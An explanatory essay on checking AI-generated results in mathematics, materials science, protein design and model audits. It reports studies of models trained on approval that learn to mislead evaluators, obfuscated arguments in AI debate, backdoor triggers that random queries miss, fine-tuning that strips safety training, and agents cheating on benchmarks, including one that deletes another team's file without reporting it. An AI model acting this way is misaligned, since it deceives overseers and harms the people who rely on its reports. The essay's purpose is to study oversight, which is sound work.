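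In February 2026, the organisers of First Proof published ten maths problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. According to Scientific American, the organisers' own trials with AI models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. This first round had no formal grading, and mathematicians discussed the submissions on a public forum. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to vet.

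OpenAI, whose staff include research mathematicians, believed its proof for problem 2 was probably right when it published its solutions on 14 February. By 20 February, after reading the official commentary and the public discussion, it had concluded that the proof was wrong, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

For the later rounds the organisers recruited experts. The October figures in the table come from First Proof (2026).

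| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the solutions | anyone on the forum | 30 invited experts | 30 invited experts |
| Length of the grading meeting | none | two days | two days |
| Longest human solution | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems graded | none formally | 4 | 5 |
| Best system's score out of 10 | – | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten | – | $117 | $36 |

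In June the organisers found three specialists for each problem and assigned two or three to each solution, which makes 78 to 117 reports, or roughly three per referee. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* notes that refereeing a typical paper takes half a year or more. The referees were paid for what Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, called a painful and thankless task. They also had an advantage over readers of a new result, because a human solution already existed for comparison.

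The referees gave one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to "reject". Some asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had repaired the error, and to call the revision minor if they were confident enough not to need to see the repair. The grade therefore depended partly on predicting what other experts could do, and such borderline cases are why the best system's June score was either six or seven.

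The hardest case was a solution to problem 8, on matroids, which are an abstract version of linear independence. The proof relied on a claim that it presented as a known fact, but one of the two citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true. They spent a long time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas, but agreed that completing one would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. A proof kernel would have stopped at the missing step, but it would not have assessed whether the claim was true or how hard it would be to prove.

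Closer checking sometimes resolved a doubt in the AI system's favor. One referee marked a step in a solution to problem 2 as unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed directly from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. Correct solutions could also be slow to check. One referee thought a solution to problem 6 was essentially flawless on a technical level but still found it quite difficult to check line by line.

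By October the systems were much better, but grading still took thirty people two days. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes the new scale, which ran from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct. Because bad answers could score below zero, systems could benefit from withholding them, and Anthropic's entry submitted only five answers. GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right at $3.60 per problem, but First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. Even the best system got negative marks for exposition on a third of its answers.

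### How far apart are experts and everyone else?

David Rein and colleagues measured the gap between experts and skilled non-experts in *GPQA* (2023), a benchmark whose main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the subject, or studying for one, wrote the questions. Other experts in the subject then tried to answer them, as did non-experts with comparable training in a different field. The non-experts could search the whole web but not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. They got 34% right, against 65% for the experts. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

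The gap is partly due to the test's design, because question writers earned bonuses when experts succeeded and non-experts failed. GPQA also measured how well people answer questions, and checking a worked solution may be easier. Still, capable people with half an hour and a search engine scored only nine percentage points above guessing. Leading AI models have since outscored the experts on this test.

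The experts scored 65%, which is low for people working in their field. Their score rises to 74% if we exclude mistakes they recognised afterwards. Some of the remaining disagreement may have been due to the question writers' mistakes, and a later exam showed how often an expert's answer key can be wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Its staff used an AI literature-search agent to look for suspicious answers, and human experts then examined 150 text-only questions. They found that published research directly contradicted 44 of the official answers, or 29%, and supported 77. The other 29 answers depended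 on assumptions the questions did not state.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson hardly counts as terrestrial matter and that, in theory, it would be a solid and would react more readily than a noble gas should.

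The exam's rules made such errors likely. Its organisers kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong, so a question with a wrong key could survive because the models had answered it correctly. Reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's team later reviewed the disputed subjects itself and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. At either figure, anyone who marks a model against the key will sometimes reject a correct answer, and only another specialist is likely to notice.

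### More work than people can read

Training an expert takes years, but an AI system can produce another paper in hours. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI repaired 14 of the papers within days and withdrew three others. First Proof's June referees spent about 60 working days on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, refereeing all 722 papers in OpenAI's release would take about 1,100 working days, and one of the papers is 199 pages long.

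Moderators at arXiv, the preprint server where most mathematicians and physicists post their papers, screen submissions but do not referee them. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called this a stopgap and described a growing number of thin papers of narrow scope. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The cap also restricts careful authors with three good papers to post, because telling good papers from bad ones takes expert readers, who are scarce.

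In 2019, the developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security flaws. They paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme would close at the end of January. More than 15% of reports had once proved genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, largely because people were submitting plausible reports written by AI.

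Stenberg had explained how much time checking reports took in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The security team had seven members, and three or four of them examined each report for between half an hour and three hours. If 20 reports contain one real flaw, and three people spend half an hour on each report, finding that flaw takes 30 hours of skilled work. Removing the reward took away a reason to send bad reports. Stenberg did not object to AI as such. His team had fixed dozens of real bugs found by a researcher who used AI tools and sorted through their output before sending it.

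### Can an assistant close the gap?

An AI assistant that can write a proof can also help someone read one by explaining terms, filling in missing steps and pointing out suspicious passages. But a person who only passes on the assistant's verdict has not checked the proof. To become an able checker, she has to use its help to accept right answers and reject wrong ones more reliably than she could alone, including when the assistant is mistaken.

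*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether a debate between two AI systems helps judges choose between answers they cannot check themselves. The judges saw a question about a story they could not read, with two possible answers. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from it, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76% with the debate and 48% with only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, because the added skill helped a debater more when it was defending the right answer.

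The judges in that experiment lacked only the text. They understood English and could recognise a decisive quotation when they saw one. A non-expert reading the matroid solution is worse off, since she could have every relevant paper open and still not know whether any of them contained the claim.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a situation closer to real disputes. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either an AI debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which might argue for the wrong side. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall, with a gain of 15.2% for people who began with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. It helped both groups, but it helped more where people already had some correct background.

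Beth Barnes described a more basic difficulty with long arguments in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can present an argument with so many steps that the honest debater cannot find the mistake, despite knowing there must be one. A judge who expects to be shown the mistake will then side with the dishonest debater. A referee with a 200-page AI proof faces a similar problem.

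Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each step is true. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and neither system can tell which one is false. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the argument. To win, the prover would have to identify a step whose probability is wrong, which it cannot do either. The guarantee is mathematical and assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Many ordinary proofs violate this assumption, because a single false step can invalidate them.

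Written criticism is simpler than a debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find faults in code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also invented faults, but people who worked with it invented fewer than the model did alone, and they wrote more thorough critiques than people without it. The participants were experienced programmers, however, who could test a suspected bug themselves.

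Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried something similar with weaker programmers in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024). They trained a model to divide its solution into pieces that people would find easy to repair. With this help, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast and matched unassisted experts. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that help can replace expertise. But participants in programming contests can run tests to find out quickly whether a repair has worked, while readers of a prose proof have no such tests.

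AI developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and had it write correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the model was not trained on their reactions, and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The model gained only about half as much accuracy as it could have from training on correctness alone.

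### When approval is the goal

This can happen without anyone asking a model to deceive. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both. Wen and another group of colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems.

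After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed on other inputs. The code also became harder to read. The evaluators might have done better with more time, but overworked reviewers are short of time too.

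In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later test, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues found the same drift in sales advice. They trained models on users' satisfaction with product recommendations, then measured how loosely a model's statements followed its internal estimate of what was true, on a scale where 1 means no connection. The score rose from 0.38 to nearly 1, while user satisfaction rose by 48%. A non-expert who chose an assistant by how helpful it felt would have preferred the worse one.

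Persuasive systems helped Khan's judges in debates, but those trained for approval misled Wen's evaluators. The difference is that Khan's judges heard an opponent and had quotations that software had verified, while Wen's evaluators had a single confident answer and little time. An ordinary chat with an AI assistant is more like what Wen's evaluators faced, though a user can improve on it by asking another company's model to argue against the answer.

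Adding more AI reviewers does not remove the need to judge their reviews. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an AI model grades mathematical submissions and is also given other AI reviews of them. Its instructions warn that these reviews may be wrong and tell the grader to check them against the submission. This is sensible advice, but a non-expert cannot follow it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* uses a second language model to grade solutions to First Proof's October problems, but cautions that the grades come from comparing final statements with the published answers, not from reviewing the proofs. This method cannot grade a new result, which has no published answer.

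### Objections that a reader can test

An assistant is most useful when it finds an objection that its user can test. Several people using different AI models reported problems with Masullo's 940-page draft within about eight hours. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months. Vakil released it a year earlier than planned.

One fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires every step to be sound. Examining one disputed page is also much easier than examining 940. A specialist still has to decide whether a reported problem is a real gap and whether the author can repair it, as the referees did with the matroid claim. If the AI models had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the proof was right, because a model can miss an error that nobody has pointed out.

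A counterexample needs less interpretation than a suspected gap. In the summer of 2026, Buzzard had AI models write an account of a theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He read it and missed a false claim. The next day, a tool from the company Logos flagged the claim and supplied an explicit counterexample. Buzzard found this much more powerful than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow, because he could check the example himself.

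Soon afterwards, on 11 July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document in which an AI model answered Alexander Grothendieck's 60-year-old question about objects called group schemes. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times always gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for group schemes, and the document described one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics by AI and asked for a Lean version.

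Four hours later he had one, written by another AI model and 1,076 lines long. He looked through the file for anything that might damage his computer, confirmed that the theorem used only Mathlib's definitions and stated the intended result, and compiled it on his laptop. This took less than five minutes. Because of his refusal, a machine did nearly all the checking instead of a scarce expert, and only the formal statement still needed his expertise.

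The following week, Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial discussed the counterexample over lunch. One argued that if it was so easy to find, people could not have thought much about the question, and perhaps the question was not so interesting. Buzzard, who had once spent a week working hard on the question, disagreed.

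## Checks that need a laboratory

Buzzard could insist on a Lean version because a computer can settle a mathematical claim. But when an AI system predicts that a new alloy is stable or that a protein will bind to a tumour, somebody has to make the alloy or protein and measure it.

### Making a predicted compound

Public databases of materials each list roughly 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable, meaning their atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Chemists have yet to make many of them, and AI models are adding more. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 of them at the University of Florida. They had to get the materials, follow a procedure, measure the product and interpret the measurement, and each step excludes some people from running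 such a check.

The team considered only compounds whose elements it already had, which included platinum, gadolinium and scandium. It also removed radioactive or toxic compounds, such as those of uranium and thallium, from one of its candidate lists. Laboratories generally need a licence for radioactive materials, so few groups could test predictions about them.

The team used arc melting because it is cheap and quick. They melted each mixture with an electric arc under argon, for 15 to 30 seconds at a time, and turned the resulting button of metal over between melts. They kept air-sensitive metals under argon while they weighed the rest. They still had to remake some samples after getting the proportions wrong or losing too much metal, and a beginner with the same equipment would probably spoil more.

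To find out what had formed, the team usually ground the product to powder and recorded how it scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure produces peaks at its own set of angles, so identifying the product means finding the combination of compounds that accounts for all the peaks. The team searched a commercial library of known patterns, which it did not publish with its data and code. It based its final fits on open databases and published structures, so an outsider can repeat those fits without buying the library.

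Eight of the 34 compounds formed in the predicted structure or another ordered structure of slightly higher energy, but chemists had already reported three of the eight. By a strict standard, only three were entirely new. In ten other samples, elements that the prediction put in separate places had apparently mixed at random. Eleven samples separated into several compounds, and the remaining five gave a different alloy or a pattern the team could not identify.

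Sometimes even a well-equipped laboratory cannot decide. Two of the compounds contained both iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally. The peaks that would show whether the two metals occupied separate positions would be at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest peak, so the check was inconclusive.

Success rates vary widely between tests. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made none of the 15 compounds it attempted and another that made 15 of 16 in a well-understood chemical family. In their own results, 11 compounds had a low predicted chance of random mixing, a lower energy than their competitors in one database, and no vibration that would make the crystal unstable. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Anyone with a computer can apply these criteria before paying for an experiment, but the team chose them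 after seeing the results, so the criteria still need to be tested on new compounds.

### Fifty experiments out of 193

The Florida team could choose its own procedure. Repeating someone else's experiment is harder, because the checker has to find out exactly what the first laboratory did and may need its cells or animals. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology attempted this from 2013 to 2020 with influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. AI systems now propose drug targets and treatments that need the same kinds of experiment. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report how far the work got:

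| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for repetition | 193 | 53 |
| Plan submitted for peer review | 97 | 32 |
| Plan accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Half of the 193 experiments dropped out before anyone submitted a plan. None had a published description full enough to follow without asking the original authors for details. The authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but with 32% they gave no help or did not reply. They shared no data for 68%. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used". The original authors therefore had a large say in who could check their work.

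One group agreed to share a plasmid (a ring of DNA) that the experiment required, but more than a year later the legal agreement for the transfer was still unfinished. The project made the plasmid again and deposited it in a public repository, where later checkers can order it.

Once laboratory work began, 51 of the 76 experiments needed changes to a plan that expert reviewers had approved, and the team made all the changes for only 21. In one experiment, tumour cells engineered to glow gave no detectable light inside mice, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to get the timing right. In another, the main experiment could start only once an added gene was active in at least 80% of the cells. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility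 Project* lists four papers for which work started but produced no outcome. Such a failure may raise doubts about the original method, but it does not refute the original finding, because nobody tested it.

The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, and the whole process took 197 weeks on average. The project dropped some workable experiments to finish others that were further along. At the same price, testing 100 AI-proposed drug targets with one experiment each would cost $5.3 million.

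*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 50 completed experiments covered 158 separate effects. The new evidence was often weaker than the original or inconsistent with it, and experts then disagreed about why. In one case, the new experiment used different cell lines from the original. Reviewers raised no concern about this beforehand, but after the results failed to match, reviewers suggested it was the reason. They may have been right, but finding out would take another experiment.

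### The A-Lab dispute

A sample of powder can be in only one laboratory at a time, but anyone can copy a measurement of it. This mattered in a dispute about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays. Software interpreted the X-ray patterns and changed the recipe if the target had not formed. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

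Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised objections on the social network X. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him and proposed a fuller analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which both chemists co-wrote, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

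They did not repeat any of the syntheses, and they had only the plots in the original paper's supplement, not the raw measurements. Their software for reading numbers off a plot had trouble with the green dots that marked the data. To recover the data, they traced the curve A-Lab had fitted and the plotted gap between that curve and the data, then added the two together. They called this "certainly not ideal", but it let them redo the analysis with the same program A-Lab had used.

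One of the compounds was Mg₃NiO₄. The prediction was a crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate places, which would produce an extra peak near 21.1°. The published pattern has no such peak. Chemists have long known, however, that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can form a solid in any proportion, with the two metals mixed at random. The width of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the proportion of nickel, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample had a width of 4.20311, which gives a nickel share of

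(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, so nickel's share of the two metals was 0.25. The simplest explanation is that A-Lab had made the familiar random mixture.

Leeman and colleagues found the same lack of evidence for an ordered structure in 24 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. The fitted curve matched the data very poorly in 18 of the 36. Three compounds were correctly identified but already known. Several of the products were related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

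Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, had answered Palgrave's first objections in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do the fitting better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the patterns by hand in *Author Correction*, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and calling the other four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title of the A-Lab paper now says "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" materials.

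Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Leeman and colleagues did not count them, so the two sides can agree about a pattern and still disagree about the number of successes. But the A-Lab team no longer defends the claim that attracted the most attention, that a robot had found dozens of materials unknown to science.

Because the plots were public, any crystallographer with a computer could examine the claim. If the data files had also been public, the critics would not have had to trace curves, and less determined readers could have checked the claim too. Answering some questions still required the sample. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the X-ray pattern of one A-Lab compound could not show whether those two elements were in separate places. Leeman and colleagues could show that the evidence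 for order was missing, but ruling out order would take a different kind of measurement.

### One measurement, hundreds of predictions

A contest called CASP makes laboratory results available for checking in a more organised way. Its subject is the shape of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold up. Learning the order of the amino acids is fairly easy, but measuring the folded shape takes specialised equipment and sometimes years of work. CASP (2026) runs the contest every two years as follows:

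1. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure tell the organisers and keep the result secret.
2. The organisers publish the order of the amino acids, and anyone may submit a predicted shape.
3. The laboratories hand over the measured structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements, and the organisers publish the predictions and scores. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge.

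The structures must stay secret because an AI model's training data might otherwise include the answers. CASP therefore asks the laboratories not to release papers, preprints, database entries or conference material about a structure until the prediction season ends.

To calculate one common score, an assessor lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. For example, percentages of 60, 75, 90 and 95 give a score of 80. Once both structures are public, anyone can repeat this calculation on a laptop.

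In 2024, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for about 150 targets in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, an average of roughly 800 per target. Entrants need computing power but not a protein laboratory. The 2020 contest was a convincing test of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, and many predictions that year were about as accurate as experiments. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024, at least one group predicted the correct fold for each single protein domain. The 2026 round concentrated on harder cases, such as antibodies bound to their antigens. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories.

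The contest still depends on a few laboratories to supply the answers. They provided about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round. Good targets are now harder to find because the organisers want proteins that AlphaFold3 struggles with.

The contest also has links to Google DeepMind, one of the best-known developers in the field. DeepMind's John Jumper sits on the contest's scientific advisory board. In July 2025 a forum post by boboviz quoted a report by the news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about 12 months. Neither the seat nor the gift gives DeepMind access to the secret structures, and outsiders can recompute the scores. Long-term reliance on a contestant's money would be a bigger problem, because the contestant could threaten to withdraw it.

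### Who tested the AI systems' ideas

CASP tests predictions about proteins that already exist. When an AI system designs a new protein, no laboratory has measured it yet, so the developer usually has to arrange a measurement.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to chosen target proteins, which is how many medicines work. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk 2026) reports that two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs independently of Anthropic. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. A sixteenth target gave no usable measurement because the protein clumped. Anthropic chose the targets and announced the results, so only the making and testing were independent. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind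 of the Point* (Horsman 2026) welcomes Anthropic's release of its instructions to Claude, the computer outputs and the experimental data, which lets outsiders reanalyse the measurements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence of binding for five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the result as 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, and says that a research partner, Onava, did the laboratory work. A partner is separate from the developer but less independent of it than a laboratory that chose to investigate by itself. The success rate is lower than Claude's, but this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is worse at the same task, because the targets were different and Claude ran existing protein-design programs, whereas GPT-6.2 produced its designs by reasoning and writing general-purpose code.

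The testers were more closely involved with Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, which suggested existing drugs and drug combinations that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that expert scientists guided the work, chose which suggestions to test first, and helped run the laboratory tests on cancer cells. The results support the suggestions that were tested, but provide little evidence of how good the system's suggestions would be without expert selection. Tests on cells also can't show that the drugs help patients.

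The Florida experiments were the most independent of these tests because an outside group picked the compounds from public databases and published its failures. Sometimes an outsider can refute part of a claim without a laboratory. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention TaCr₂O₆, a compound that a generative AI model had proposed. Chemists had made its disordered form in 1971, so anyone who found the old paper could see that it was not new.

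### Hiring a laboratory

Contract laboratories make and measure things for paying customers, and cloud laboratories let customers specify experiments over the internet, often for robots to carry out. With either, a checker does not need to own equipment or be skilled at using it. Both suit protein design especially well because a protein's design is a string of letters, which a checker can send to a laboratory on another continent without negotiating the transfer of physical material such as a plasmid or a mouse.

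Horsman estimates that testing Claude's designs probably cost more than $100,000, or about $76 for each of the 1,320. A sceptic could check the result for far less by paying a different laboratory to test ten of the 354 reported successes, chosen at random. If a third of the 354 were false, the chance that all ten would work is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. Ten tests would cost under $1,000 at the same rate, although a small order would probably cost more per design.

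*“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* (Jiang, 2026) describes a Chinese contest, launched in September, that will make and test at least 5,000 AI-designed proteins for free. Teams from universities and companies anywhere in the world can enter. All designs that pass an initial screening go through the same standard tests, so the results will also allow a fair comparison between AI systems.

Hired laboratories can also save time. The cancer project already had standard contracts with its laboratories through Science Exchange, a marketplace for research services, and Errington and colleagues say that this got experiments started much faster. Preparation took three weeks or less for at least half of the 29 papers with accepted plans. The experiments still took 90 weeks on average, because tumours needed time to grow and missing details had to be found.

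Robots may help with missing details, since a programmer has to give a robot every temperature and quantity explicitly. But repeating the instructions is only part of a check. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a robotic chemist called ChemAgents that carried out a task in a new laboratory. This showed that the system could follow the procedure there, but it did not independently confirm what the procedure had produced. A-Lab's robots could mix and heat powders well, but problems arose when software interpreted the results.

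If most developers send their proteins to the same few companies, a flaw in one company's test could give the same false result to every developer that uses it. A second laboratory using a different method would give better protection than a second test at the first. Some tests will remain unavailable even to people who can pay. Many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a responsible one would turn away a stranger who wanted to test whether an AI-designed toxin works.

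## Checks that need private data or the model itself

For claims about a closed model or a confidential dataset, permission is usually the requirement that the fewest people meet. OpenAI decides who sees the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its strongest models, and an outsider cannot buy access to them, though she could hire a laboratory to test an AI-designed protein for $1,000. A hospital likewise decides, within the law, who sees its patients' records.

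### What each kind of access lets a checker do

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains how an auditor's access limits the claims she can check. With *black-box* access, she can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, she can inspect the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) and can *fine-tune* the model (train it further). *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, source code, internal test results and other records of how the company built and uses the system. An auditor can have either the weights or these records without the other.

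A tester's results now also depend on whether the developer has switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. It also matters whether she can read the full reasoning that leading models write out before they answer, which companies often hide from customers.

| Access | A claim it helps to check | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | The model gives a wrong dose for a certain drug | any customer |
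| Queries with safeguards off | The model can break into a well-defended network | government testers, approved security firms |
| Internal reasoning | An agent knew it was breaking a rule | the developer and investigators it invites |
| Weights and activations | A little extra training would undo the model's refusals | the developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Training data and company records | The test questions were not in the training data | the developer and auditors it admits |

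A single bad answer can prove that a fault exists, and any customer can try to reproduce it by asking the same question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query a system without seeing inside it, as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the real system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than access to the model's internals.

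Queries give much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests of one kind produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests would fail. But somebody might have trained the model to misbehave only when it reads a particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ such phrases, so random queries would almost certainly miss the right one.

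An auditor who has the model's weights can search for faults more efficiently by calculating gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. The auditor can then work towards a failure step by step instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore make up for some of the missing access, although an attack developed on one model won't always work on another.

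Activations can help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. She can query the model and compare its answers to people who call themselves conservative or liberal. If she also has the activations, she can train a small program to tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence than similar answers alone that the model does not pander in this way. It is still not conclusive, since a better program might detect the difference.

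When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples, so an auditor with permission to fine-tune can find out what a model would do without that training.

Checking some claims requires more than access to the model. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a hidden model's test score, but finding out whether the test questions were in its training data normally requires searching that data. Some widely used training sets were public, so researchers could examine them without a company's permission, and they found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

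### Public models, private questions

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%.

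In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the agent could see. If its instructions made clear that the file was in use, it behaved badly, but if the only sign was in an obscure log, it may just have been careless. An outsider would need the full scenario to judge, but Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

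An outsider can still get access to many of the same models, write 25 scenarios of her own and compare the rankings. If they differed, she would not know whether her scenarios or Gray Swan's were at fault. The published data, which anyone may reuse, give results for each model and environment and show how uncertain the figures are. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

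*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a public benchmark that hides known opportunities to cheat in coding tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one without a person or another AI model interpreting its behaviour. Efroni released all the environments and the records of what the agents did. Anybody can rerun the test or look for mistakes in it, but a developer can also use the released material to train a model to pass. The results may become less informative as newer models learn from the published tasks.

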